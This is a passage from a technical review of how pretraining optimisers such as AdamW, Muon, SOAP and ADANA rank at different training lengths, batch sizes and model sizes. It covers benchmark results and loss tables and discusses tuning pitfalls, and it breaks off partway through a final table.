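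Bjorck and colleagues think that Meta made an error of this kind with Llama itself. They trained the 7-billion-parameter architecture on 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens and extrapolated the best learning rate to 1 trillion, the length of Meta's run. They got 0.000115, whereas Meta had used 0.0003, about 2.6 times as much. They estimate that this raised the loss by at most 0.027 nats, the increase from the same relative error at 100 billion tokens. Under the refitted law, a 100-billion-token run would need about 1.5 times as many tokens to lower its loss by 0.027 nats. That factor is as large as the advantage that Qiu and colleagues measured for Muon over AdamW.

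The parabola can also understate the danger of a learning rate that is too high. Bjorck and colleagues had to leave two runs out of the fits because training diverged. Both were runs of 800 billion tokens at the highest rate tested. In a comparison of optimisers, a failure like this could make a good method look useless.

Wide optima therefore make it fairly safe to reuse settings in a run a few times as long as the tuning run, if the expected difference between the optimisers is large. They don't justify tuning at the compute-optimal length and comparing optimisers at a hundred times that length. The optimisers' optima also need to be about equally wide. When Everett and Qiu retuned memory and learning rate at 128 times the compute-optimal length, retuning helped AdamW and Muon more than twice as much as SOAP.

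Finding the best settings at three or more short lengths and extrapolating with a scaling law takes less compute than tuning the longest run directly. Bjorck and colleagues did this for Llama. Each optimiser needs its own extrapolation, because a law fitted to AdamW could favour AdamW. Bergsma and colleagues expect their weight-decay law to carry over to SOAP but perhaps not to Shampoo. Dang and colleagues tested batch-size rules on Muon and found that the *Power Lines* rule came closest to full retuning for language models, while a different rule worked better for image classification.

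## Optimiser rankings at several training lengths

No optimiser leads at every training length. When each length gets its own run, Muon usually wins near the compute-optimal length, and SOAP matches or beats it in runs at least eight times as long. AdamW does worse than both in most comparisons, though it overtook SOAP in one benchmark. ADANA, the variant of Adam whose momentum memory grows during the run, is far behind Muon in short runs and passes it only in very long ones.

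### Crossings within a run

The ranking of optimisers can also change during a single run. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) used AdamW, Lion and Sophia to train models with 2.7 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, close to the compute-optimal length. In the runs without repeated text, Lion's loss fell fastest at first, but AdamW finished with the lowest loss.

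This crossing does not mean that Lion is the better choice for a short run, because the learning rate at that point was still following a schedule planned for 60 billion tokens, and decay can lower one optimiser's loss more than another's. Schlotthauer and colleagues trained at only one length, so they could not test whether Lion would do better in a shorter run with a schedule planned for that length.

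Wen and colleagues found that changing a single hyperparameter, such as weight decay, could have the same effect, making the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. They ranked optimisers only by the final losses of runs planned for each training length.

### Muon, SOAP and Kron up to 16×

The benchmark by Wen and colleagues covers eleven optimisers and models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Four of the optimisers are matrix-preconditioned: Muon, its close relative Scion, SOAP and Kron. Like Shampoo, Kron keeps a matrix for each side of a weight matrix, but it learns these matrices in small steps. The other seven, including AdamW, Lion and Sophia, work entry by entry.

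They tuned the optimisers in three phases. In the first, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated this until nothing improved. They did this for the 130-million-parameter model at Chinchilla ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and for the 300- and 520-million-parameter models at a ratio of 1. In the second phase, they tuned the two larger models at ratios of 2, 4 and 8, varying only the settings whose best value had changed with model size or training length. AdamW had four such settings (the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), and Muon had one, the learning rate.

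In the third phase, they fitted formulas to the best settings and extrapolated them to models with 1.2 billion parameters and to runs at 16×. As a check, they did a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and 1×. The extrapolated settings came within 0.003 nats of the best result.

Such careful tuning matters because the differences between optimisers are small. For AdamW on the 300-million-parameter model at 1×, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Muon's advantage over the tuned AdamW was 0.040, only slightly more than the 0.035 AdamW gained from these changes.

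The final losses for two of the model sizes were:

| Model | Optimiser | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | AdamW | 3.529 | 3.409 | 3.322 | 3.262 |
| 130 million | Muon | 3.464 | 3.369 | 3.296 | 3.240 |
| 130 million | SOAP | 3.487 | 3.376 | 3.295 | 3.240 |
| 130 million | Kron | 3.492 | 3.389 | 3.307 | 3.239 |
| 520 million | AdamW | 3.110 | 3.023 | 2.958 | 2.913 |
| 520 million | Muon | 3.073 | 3.002 | 2.945 | 2.900 |
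| 520 million | SOAP | 3.079 | 3.004 | 2.957 | 2.899 |
| 520 million | Kron | 3.084 | 3.009 | 2.946 | 2.900 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that Muon is best up to 4× and that SOAP and Kron overtake it at 8×. Muon's lead is well supported at 1×, where it beats SOAP by 0.023 nats on the smaller model and 0.006 on the larger. At 8×, the three optimisers are within 0.001 nats of one another on these two models and within 0.002 on the 300-million-parameter model. These differences are smaller than the 0.003 nats the researchers required before accepting a new setting, so 8× is better described as a tie. SOAP's loss of 2.957 on the larger model at 4× is also out of line with its other results, so errors of several thousandths of a nat probably remain.

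The runs at 16× are better evidence that SOAP overtakes Muon. SOAP beat Muon on both the 130-million-parameter and the 300-million-parameter model. NAdamW also beat Muon on the smaller model. NAdamW is a version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum, which gives the newest gradient extra weight. The settings for these runs were extrapolated, so Muon may have done worse partly because its learning rate was poor. Wen and colleagues suspect that SOAP and Kron gain in long runs because they adapt to differences between directions in the parameters, whereas Muon evens out those differences.

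They calculated token multipliers from a curve fitted to AdamW's final losses at each model size. No optimiser's multiplier exceeded about 1.4. They report that the multipliers of Muon, SOAP and Kron grow with training length. In the same kind of fit to the 130-million-parameter losses in the table, SOAP's multiplier rises from about 1.2 at 1× to 1.4 at 8×. Muon's stays between 1.3 and 1.4, even though its lead over AdamW shrinks from 0.065 to 0.022 nats.

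For the largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, the multipliers of Muon, SOAP and NAdamW all fell to about 1.1, so the matrix-preconditioned optimisers no longer had a clear lead over NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. At 8×, AdamW and Muon also had nearly the same average score on ten benchmarks (67.2% and 67.0%). The fits that put Muon marginally behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters extend this trend.

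### AdamW overtaking SOAP

Semenov and colleagues reached a different ranking, partly because they used other batch sizes and tuned differently. They also compared eleven optimisers, training about 2,900 models. AdEMAMix and MARS did especially well. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS corrects each gradient for its change since the previous step to reduce noise. Their main version of Muon, D-Muon, applies weight decay to all parameters.

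For a 124-million-parameter model trained with small batches of 16,000 tokens, D-Muon performed best in the shortest runs, which used 1 billion tokens. AdEMAMix performed best in longer runs of up to 16.8 billion tokens, about 7 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, while AdamW rose to second. With batches eight times larger, AdEMAMix again performed best in the longer runs, but SOAP and D-Muon stayed ahead of AdamW.

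The clearest reversal involving AdamW came when Semenov and colleagues trained a 720-million-parameter dense model with batches of 1 million tokens. Their runs lasted 8,000, 16,000 and 48,000 steps, or roughly 0.6, 1.1 and 3.4 times the compute-optimal length. SOAP beat AdamW up to about the compute-optimal length, but AdamW finished ahead in the longest run. AdEMAMix and MARS beat both by a wide margin. Sophia beat AdamW in the shortest run but then fell well behind.

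The reversals could be artefacts of tuning, though not of comparing intermediate checkpoints, because each run finished with its own learning-rate decay. Semenov and colleagues tuned the 720-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and reused the settings for the run three times as long. If SOAP's best settings change more with training length than AdamW's do, that alone could let AdamW overtake it.

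The result of their comparison between SOAP and AdEMAMix depended on β₃, the coefficient that controls AdEMAMix's slow average. At 0.999, the average covers about 1,000 steps. When they kept this value in a run of 256,000 steps on a 124-million-parameter model, SOAP overtook AdEMAMix. When they raised β₃ to 0.9999, extending the average to about 10,000 steps, AdEMAMix regained the lead. After they had retuned the optimisers for 16.8 billion tokens, doubling the length to 33.6 billion did not change the ranking.

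Semenov and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 520 million total parameters on 5.5 and 44 billion tokens, using settings from the 124-million-parameter dense model. The rankings were similar to those for the dense model, but SOAP beat AdEMAMix in the longer run. The researchers expect that retuning AdEMAMix's coefficients might reverse this result too.

Training length can also change which settings work best for a single optimiser. AdamW with a weight decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with the usual 0.1 at every length except the longest. A benchmark that used 0.1 for one optimiser and 0.5 for another could therefore find a reversal in their ranking caused by weight decay rather than by their update rules.

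### From 1× to 256×

Most developers of small models train well beyond the lengths in these benchmarks. Llama 3 8B, for example, had a Chinchilla ratio of about 94. Everett and Qiu covered this range by using very small models, with ratios of up to 256 for 51 million parameters, 32 for 124 million and 8 for 253 million. Their longest runs used about 260 billion tokens. They compared AdamW, Muon, SOAP and ADANA, and searched for the best learning rate separately for every optimiser, model size and length.

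They first found that several other choices, including the shape of the learning-rate decay, should change with training length. When both schedules ended at zero, linear decay gave a lower loss than cosine decay at 1×, but a higher loss at 8× and 32×. This held for all four optimisers, so a poor choice of schedule may affect their losses more than their ranking.

Another was weight decay. For a run at Chinchilla ratio f with S steps, the rule that Everett and Qiu fitted sets the fraction of each weight removed per step, at the peak learning rate, to

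8 × √f / S

The total decay over a run therefore grows as the square root of f. But S grows in proportion to f, so the decay per step falls as 1/√f. For the 51-million-parameter model, it falls from about 0.0041 at 1× to 0.00026 at 256×. This agrees with Semenov and colleagues, who found that weaker weight decay works better in long runs. The rule would reduce weight decay by a factor of 4.1 between 1 and 16.8 billion tokens, close to the factor of five between their two settings.

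The best memory, roughly the number of recent steps an optimiser averages over, also grew with training length. Everett and Qiu tested this on the 51-million-parameter model by varying the averaging coefficient for squared gradients in AdamW and SOAP and for momentum in Muon, retuning the learning rate each time. The last column gives the improvement at 128× over a fixed memory of 50 steps.

| Optimiser | Best memory at 1× (steps) | Best memory at 128× (steps) | Gain from retuning at 128× (nats) |
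|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 20 | 1,280 | 0.0033 |
| Muon | 20 | 640 | 0.0036 |
| SOAP | 40 | 1,280 | 0.0013 |

Run length grew from about 1,900 steps to 249,000, so the longest of these memories covered only about half a percent of the run. Longer memory also needed a lower learning rate. Several neighbouring memory lengths often worked almost equally well, so the exact values matter less than the trend.

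Muon's advantage over AdamW changed little with training length. Its token multiplier was 1.4 to 1.7 over most of the range. Retuning both optimisers' memory at every length did not change this pattern. SOAP's multiplier was 1.3 to 1.7, but rose to about 1.9 at 128× on the smallest model. At the longest lengths, SOAP overtook Muon on both the 51- and the 124-million-parameter models, which supports the 16× results of Wen and colleagues.

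Some of the multipliers at the longest lengths are extrapolations. When an optimiser reaches a lower loss than AdamW did in its longest run, the number of tokens AdamW would need to match it must be estimated from the fitted curve. SOAP's multiplier of 1.9 is not an extrapolation, because it corresponds to an AdamW run at about 243×, just inside the measured range. However, it rests on a single random seed, as do the paper's other comparisons.

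### ADANA's late gains

At 2×, ADANA needed far more tokens than Muon or SOAP to reach the same loss, with a multiplier of 0.59 to 0.63 relative to Muon and 0.63 to 0.69 relative to SOAP. With longer training, it passed Muon and came close to SOAP.

The length at which it should pass Muon follows roughly from its multiplier over AdamW, which grows as about f^0.15 to f^0.20. If Muon's multiplier is constant and ADANA starts at 0.6 of Muon's efficiency, the run has to become longer by a factor of

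(1 / 0.6)^(1/0.20) ≈ 13 to (1 / 0.6)^(1/0.15) ≈ 30

Starting from 2×, ADANA would catch Muon between 26× and 60×. Only the 51-million-parameter model has runs beyond 32×, so the evidence that ADANA stays ahead comes mostly from this one very small model. Everett and Qiu acknowledge that the trends against Muon and SOAP rely heavily on the longest runs.

ADANA also had two changes to its schedule in the strongest comparison. The first reduces weight decay roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The second, momentum cooldown, shortens the memory when the learning rate is falling quickly. When the learning rate decays linearly, it keeps the memory within the number of steps left, so that old gradients do not dominate the final updates.

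ADANA's advantage did not come only from these changes. Everett and Qiu tried weight decay that weakens during training with all four optimisers. It helped SOAP a little, made no consistent difference to AdamW, and harmed Muon in long runs, so they used whichever form of weight decay worked better for each. Momentum cooldown did little for AdamW. ADANA gained on AdamW even without either change. It also did so when they retuned AdamW's memory for every training length, so a fixed memory that is too short does not explain why AdamW lost ground.

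The batch size is a more serious limitation. The main runs used about 524,000 tokens per batch. In a test of larger batches at 8×, ADANA began to lose efficiency at a smaller batch size than AdamW, even with some retuning. Its late advantage may therefore not carry over to training with large batches.

### Controlling the size of the weights

Muon's multiplier may also depend on how the experimenter controls the size of the weight matrices. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a method called Hyperball. A transformer's normalisation layers largely cancel changes in the size of many weight matrices, so mainly the direction of each matrix matters, treating the matrix as one long list of numbers. A step of a given length changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one, so weight decay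 indirectly sets how fast the direction changes by keeping the matrix small.

Hyperball sets this speed directly. If u is the update proposed by Muon and R is the matrix's size at the start, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the rule is

W ← R × unit(W − η R × unit(u))

where "unit" rescales a matrix to size one. Muon chooses the direction of the step, the learning rate η fixes its length relative to the weights, and the final rescaling returns the matrix to size R.

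At 1.2 billion parameters, the multiplier over AdamW for Muon with Hyperball rose from about 1.2 at 1× to 1.3 at 8×, while for Muon with ordinary weight decay it stayed at about 1.1, as in the first benchmark. At every training length, Hyperball started slightly behind weight decay and overtook it as the learning rate fell, so comparing checkpoints from before the fall would have favoured the wrong method.

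In a second experiment covering a wider range, Wen, Dang and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model on 1 to 128 billion tokens, up to about 49×, and searched for the best learning rate at each length. Hyperball gave a lower loss than weight decay at every length. Curves fitted to the results level off at 3.065 nats with Hyperball and 3.079 with weight decay, which would mean that Hyperball keeps an advantage however long training continues. But both limits are extrapolations, and a small error in either could erase the 0.014-nat difference.

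They also reported runs with 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, or about 1×, in which Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 nats below AdamW's. By the refitted loss law of Besiroglu and colleagues, that gap corresponds to a multiplier of about 2, compared with 1.2 at the same ratio with 1.2 billion parameters. They chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so some of the gap may come from a poorly tuned AdamW.

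Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, argue that controlling the size of the weights matters more as training continues. They add up the learning rate divided by the size of the matrix over all T steps:

C = η/‖W₀‖ + η/‖W₁‖ + … + η/‖W_(T−1)‖

This sum limits how far a matrix can move relative to its size. Without weight decay, Muon's matrices can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The sum then grows only as log T, and late steps barely change a matrix's direction. With weight decay or a fixed matrix size, the sum grows at least in proportion to T. In a 20,000-step test on a 160-million-parameter model, the best run with weight decay reached a final loss about 0.023 nats lower than the best run without it.

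The paper's own method, MuonGS, falls between these extremes. It removes the part of Muon's update that points along the current weights, which would change the weight matrix's norm but not its direction. The norm can still grow, but no faster than √t, and the sum grows at least as fast as √T.

Glentis and colleagues compared MuonGS with Muon and Hyperball on models with 160 and 400 million parameters, at training lengths from 1× to 8×, and tuned the learning rate at every length. MuonGS was ahead in the longer runs, where Hyperball would have needed an estimated 7–15% more tokens to match it. MuonGS was also ahead at both lengths they tried on a mixture-of-experts model with 135 million active parameters. The theory does not explain this lead. MuonGS has a weaker guarantee than Hyperball on how fast the sum grows, and a large enough sum allows the weights to keep moving but does not ensure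 that the model improves.

### A long run with Mamba-2

Nearly all these experiments used transformers. Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Meets Mamba*, tested Muon on Mamba-2, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Their model had 130 million parameters. Muon worked best when they applied it only to the output matrix of each layer and left everything else to AdamW. They compared this combination with pure AdamW on educational web text:

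| Tokens | Chinchilla ratio | Loss, AdamW | Loss, Muon on output matrices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.4× | 3.359 | 3.276 | 0.083 |
| 2.6 billion | 1× | 3.151 | 3.108 | 0.043 |
| 50 billion | 19× | 2.903 | 2.885 | 0.017 |

Muon's lead in loss shrank to a fifth of its starting size, but AdamW never caught up. This does not mean that Muon saved a smaller share of the tokens. A curve through AdamW's three losses suggests that AdamW would need roughly 1.4, 1.3 and 1.8 times as many tokens to match Muon at the three training lengths. The last figure is very uncertain, because three points determine the curve exactly and the longest comparison used only one seed. Battalov and colleagues also interpret the result as a saving in tokens rather than a lower final loss.

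The learning rates for all three lengths came from tuning runs of 0.2 billion tokens. The longest run was 250 times as long as those, so either optimiser could have done better with retuning. On seven tests without fine-tuning, the models trained on 50 billion tokens averaged 41.7% with AdamW and 42.0% with Muon, so the remaining gap between the optimisers had no clear practical effect.

### Winners in short and long runs

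When the leading optimiser changes with training length in finished runs, the old and new leaders usually both beat AdamW. The main exception is at 720 million parameters, where AdamW overtook SOAP in runs that reused settings. The longest runs used the smallest models, so nobody has yet compared these optimisers at both the size and the training length of a model such as Llama 3 8B.

The table leaves out crossings within a run.

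| Study | Models | Chinchilla ratios | Tuning | Winner when short | Winner when long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, first study | 130–520 million | 1× to 8×, some 16× | repeated at each length up to 8×, extrapolated to 16× | Muon | Muon, SOAP and Kron level at 8×; SOAP ahead of Muon at 16× |
| Wen and colleagues, first study | 1.2 billion | 1× to 8× | extrapolated from smaller models | Muon, SOAP and NAdamW close together | Muon, SOAP and NAdamW close together |
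| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million, small batches | 0.4× to 7× | near 1×, then mostly reused | D-Muon | AdEMAMix |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | 0.6× to 3.4× | near 1×, then reused | AdEMAMix and MARS; SOAP ahead of AdamW | AdEMAMix and MARS; AdamW ahead of SOAP |
| Everett and Qiu | 51–253 million | 1× to 256× | learning rate at each length, weight decay by formula | Muon and SOAP | SOAP, with ADANA close behind and ahead of Muon |
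| Wen and colleagues, second study | 130 million | 0.4× to 49× | learning rate at each length | Muon with Hyperball | Muon with Hyperball |
| Glentis and colleagues | 160 and 400 million | 1× to 8× | learning rate at each length | no clear leader | MuonGS |
| Battalov and colleagues | Mamba-2, 130 million | 0.4× to 19× | at 0.08×, then reused | Muon on output matrices | Muon on output matrices |

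## Why optimiser benchmarks disagree

Published estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW range from almost nothing to a factor of two. Qiu and colleagues contrast two of these results. One group found a steady 2× advantage for models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while Wen and colleagues, in their first benchmark, found at most 1.4×, falling to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. Training length alone is unlikely to explain this spread, because when Everett and Qiu varied it more than a hundredfold, Muon's token multiplier mostly stayed between 1.4 and 1.7. The experimenters also tuned the optimisers differently, used different rules to adjust settings for larger models, chose different batch sizes, and measured training resources in different units. Each of these choices can change a result as much as training length does.

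### Tuning the baseline

A poorly tuned baseline inflates a new optimiser's measured gain, and some published rankings could only have come from incomplete tuning. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam's update becomes ηm/ε, which is SGD with momentum at a learning rate of η/ε. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than SGD with momentum, yet in some comparisons Adam did worse. Choi and others showed in 2019 that rankings change once experimenters tune every hyperparameter, including those they usually leave alone (recounted in Xin, *Tune the Baseline First*, 2026). *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) proposed that benchmarks should also count the compute used to search for hyperparameters.

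Xin measured how much of one reported gain survives tuning. The gain was for a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls, so this is a comparison of two versions of Muon, not of Muon with AdamW. If η is the current learning rate and η_max its peak, the two versions remove these fractions of each weight per step:

constant decay: ηλ

scaled decay: ηλ × (η / η_max)

When both versions used the same settings, the variant led by 0.035 bits per byte (loss per byte of text, using base-2 logarithms) on the smallest model. That was equivalent to using 1.52 times the compute. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each version, the lead fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, equivalent to 1.03 times the compute.

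The shared setting had far too much weight decay for both versions. The best value of ηλ was about a fifth of the shared value for constant decay and about a quarter for scaled decay. Over a whole run, the scaled rule applies only 73% as much decay as the constant rule, so the excess hurt it less. Lowering λ gives constant decay most of the benefit of scaling.

Xin repeated the comparison on larger models, always with 120 training tokens per active parameter. The table shows results from tuning only the product ηλ, which left a slightly larger gap at the smallest size than the full search did.

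| Active parameters | Lead with shared settings (bits per byte) | Lead after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

An experimenter who used the shared settings would conclude that the variant matters less as models grow, while the tuned results suggest that it matters more. The evidence for the second trend is weak because the two larger models had only one random seed per setting, some of the best values lay outside the range Xin tested, and all three models are tiny.

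The amount of tuning can also determine which optimiser performs best. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 configurations each of Muon and NAdamW on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and language modelling. They scored each configuration by dividing a fixed time budget by the time it took to reach a target, so higher scores are better.

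| Optimiser | Best single configuration for all nine tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 |

NAdamW does slightly better than Muon if one configuration must be used for every task, but Muon does much better if the developer can tune for each task. Muon's search covered five hyperparameters and NAdamW's covered three, so 100 trials explored Muon's search space less thoroughly.

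Trying even a few configurations makes a large difference to the loss. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested Muon and AdamW with 23 configurations each on four small tasks. One configuration chosen at random would give a loss averaging 13.7% above the best for Muon and 7.5% above the best for AdamW. With the best of ten, these gaps fell to 0.7% and 0.1%.

### Settings carried over to larger models

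Experimenters usually tune settings on a small model and use a rule to adjust them for larger ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that poor rules are the main reason Muon's advantage seems to shrink as models grow.

Their rule for the learning rate aims to keep the effect of one update on a layer's output the same at every width. Take a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, all of roughly size one. In an AdamW update, every entry of the weight matrix changes by about η, and the changes add up over the inputs, so each output moves by about η × d_in. The learning rate should therefore fall as 1/d_in. Muon's orthogonalised update roughly preserves the length of the input, which is √d_in, and spreads it over d_out outputs. Each output then moves by about η × √(d_in/d_out), so

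best learning rate for AdamW ∝ 1 / d_in

best learning rate for Muon ∝ √(d_out / d_in)

For a square matrix, Muon's learning rate should stay the same however wide the model is.

As models get wider, weight decay needs a different adjustment for each optimiser. Qiu and colleagues found that the fraction of each weight removed per step, ηλ (the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient), should fall roughly as 1/width for all the optimisers they tested. AdamW's η already falls at that rate, so λ can stay fixed, but Muon's η does not fall, so λ must be reduced instead. An experimenter who keeps λ fixed out of habit gives larger Muon models too much weight decay.

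Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million parameters, then used scaling rules to choose the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion, always training on 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept an advantage of about 1.4× over AdamW at every size. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage shrank quickly. When they scaled both of Muon's settings as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's advantage fell below 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters. They also tried halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models, and none of these changes lowered the loss.

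This could explain the decline to 1.1× in the first benchmark of Wen and colleagues, who adjusted only Muon's learning rate as their models grew. It might also explain why Semenov and colleagues found shrinking gains. Wen and colleagues later recovered part of the advantage with Hyperball, which also made settings easier to carry over. When they increased the depth of a narrow model from 4 to 512 layers, Muon's best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and about 4 with weight decay.

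Two different remedies restored much of the lost advantage, which suggests that the decline came largely from the settings. Qiu and colleagues also kept the number of tokens per parameter constant, so training length relative to model size cannot explain the decline they produced with the wrong rules. Some disagreement remains, since Muon with Hyperball gained only about 1.2× at the training length where Qiu and colleagues found 1.4×.

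### Batch size

Dang and colleagues varied the batch size while keeping the amount of training text fixed. They trained a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens with five optimisers and retuned each one at every batch size. The runs had about 13,000 steps with batches of 128,000 tokens, but only about 800 with batches of 2 million.

SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of up to 1 million tokens, by as much as 0.012 nats. With batches of 2 million it came third, with a loss 0.021 nats higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was 0.0035 nats lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens but 0.0037 nats higher at 2 million. Shampoo also had the lowest loss at the largest batch size when the researchers replaced weight decay with Hyperball.

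A smaller batch allows more steps but makes each one noisier. Dang and colleagues proved that this trade-off can reverse the ranking of two optimisers even when both have their best settings. They compared SGD with Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, on a bowl-shaped loss like the one Zhang and colleagues used.

A small example shows how the reversal works. Suppose that a steep direction has curvature 1, a starting loss of 1 and no noise. A shallow direction has curvature 0.01, a starting loss of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.1 per example. Each method can use 100 examples and has the best constant learning rate for its batch size:

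| Batch size | Steps | Final loss, SGD | Final loss, Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.098 | 0.048 |

When each batch contains one example, SGD takes enough steps to remove the loss in the steep direction, and its steps in the shallow direction are small enough to limit the noise, whereas Newton's method amplifies the noise in the shallow direction. When all 100 examples form a single batch, the noise is much smaller, and Newton's method removes most of the loss in both directions in one step, while SGD hardly moves in the shallow direction.

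Methods that speed up progress in shallow directions should therefore benefit from large batches, while methods that amplify noise less should have the advantage with small ones. This explains the experiments only partly, because SOAP, Muon and Shampoo all precondition the gradient, and the theory does not predict which of them should win at a given batch size.

Dang and colleagues also found that a few steep directions strongly affect training in a real language model. They took checkpoints from a Muon run with small batches and continued training with updates that imitated batches 16 times larger, raising the learning rate by a standard rule. This gave a higher loss than continuing with small batches. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions removed 35–59.5% of the difference for most of the run. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed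 the difference by at most 3%. The benefit disappeared near the end of the run, when the learning rate had decayed.

The effects of batch size and training length are easy to confuse because the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens. If an experimenter lengthens the runs but keeps the batch size fixed, the batch becomes smaller relative to the critical batch size, which may change the optimisers' ranking.

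### Experiments on larger models

Large models usually train with large batches, so model size and batch size tend to change together. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens, or 1,000 tokens per active parameter. They trained another with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens, or 125 per active parameter. The AdamW runs used batches of 25 million tokens.

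Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the smaller model when both used the same batch size. It also finished with a lower loss on the larger model, even though its batches were twice the size of AdamW's and it therefore took roughly half as many steps. In benchmarks of the larger model, Muon averaged 63.5 on programming tests against AdamW's 59.0, but 80.8 on mathematics against 84.0. When the researchers increased the batch size further, AdamW's results got worse, while Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

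These experiments show that Muon can still beat AdamW in long runs with billions of active parameters, but they don't give a token multiplier. Khona and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each optimiser. They scaled Muon's updates to the same typical size as AdamW's and used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout. Qiu and colleagues consider this scaling incorrect for models of different widths, so Muon's advantage might have been larger with better settings.

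SOAP's results depended on an implementation detail. The standard version recomputes its axes every ten steps and leaves out the latest gradient. With large batches, this caused temporary loss spikes in a dense model with 621 million parameters. In a dense model with 8 billion, training diverged and SOAP did much worse than AdamW. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by recomputing the axes at every step and including the latest gradient. They also changed how SOAP estimates the relationships between gradient entries, which made training even more stable. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, the improved version stayed slightly ahead of Muon for most of the run. A benchmark of the standard version at 8 billion parameters would have ranked SOAP last because of a fault that did little harm in the smaller model.

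### Tokens, steps and seconds

Muon needs more computation per step than AdamW, so a saving in tokens can disappear when the experimenter measures time. For a square weight matrix of width m, each Newton–Schulz round takes three matrix multiplications of m³ multiply-adds each, and five rounds take 15m³. The forward and backward passes take 3m² multiply-adds per token, or 3m²B for a batch of B tokens. The extra computation as a share of these passes is therefore

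15m³ / (3m²B) = 5m / B

Muon adds 31% to the computation with matrices of width 256 and batches of 4,096 tokens, but only 0.08% with a width of 4,096 and batches of 25 million tokens. If every GPU in a group repeats Muon's whole calculation instead of sharing it, this percentage is multiplied by the number of GPUs.

Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW on a single GPU, both by amount of training data and by training time. They used two small language models, with batches of 4,096 tokens, and two versions of an image-classification task. The table gives the difference in validation loss averaged over the whole run.

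| Task | Equal data | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 18 million parameters | Muon 3.3% better | AdamW 7.0% better |
| Language, 34 million parameters | Muon 4.5% better | AdamW 3.4% better |
| Images, classes of equal size | Muon 17.0% better | Muon 19.7% better |
| Images, classes of very unequal size | Muon 22.4% better | Muon 22.3% better |

In Akhtar and colleagues' experiments, Muon processed data at 34–47% of AdamW's speed. Its updates took 56–70% of the training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW's. Muon's gain per image was large enough to make up for its slower speed, but its gain per token was not. In the smaller language model, whose matrices mostly have a width of 256, the updates took far longer than the amount of arithmetic would suggest, possibly because small matrix multiplications use the GPU inefficiently. The experiments did not measure this effect separately.

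The language runs were also extremely short, at about 20 million tokens. That is roughly one token per parameter, or at most about a twentieth of the compute-optimal length. AdamW's lead in time is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead with larger batches, faster software or longer training.

Slower steps can still be a problem in large models. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at every size after the same number of steps, but its steps took longer, which could cancel the advantage in training time. They took longer because each GPU had to collect the full momentum matrices from the others and repeat the same orthogonalisation. The researchers shortened each step by 16–24% by orthogonalising only every third step and using a normalisation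 that needs less computation in between. Image quality stayed within 0.5% of ordinary Muon's in the smaller models and improved in the larger ones.

A matrix-preconditioned optimiser can still win when optimisers are compared by training time. The AlgoPerf benchmark measures how long optimisers take to reach set targets on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlgoPerf's first competition drew 18 entries, and that a version of Shampoo designed for many processors won the category that allowed tuning.

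Besides tokens and time, optimisers can be compared by gradient evaluations, arithmetic operations and memory, which Xu (2026) lists in *Survey of Optimizers*. For instance, an optimiser that needs less memory may allow a larger batch and so finish sooner without saving any tokens. Qiu and colleagues count the operations in the forward and backward passes but not those in the optimiser, so their 1.4× figure is not a measured saving in time.

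### How the target sets the training length

A benchmark that measures the time to reach a target loss also sets how far from convergence the models are when they reach it. The table below uses the refitted loss law of Besiroglu and colleagues for a 1-billion-parameter model, whose converged loss is 2.174 nats.

| Target loss | Above converged loss | Tokens needed | Chinchilla ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
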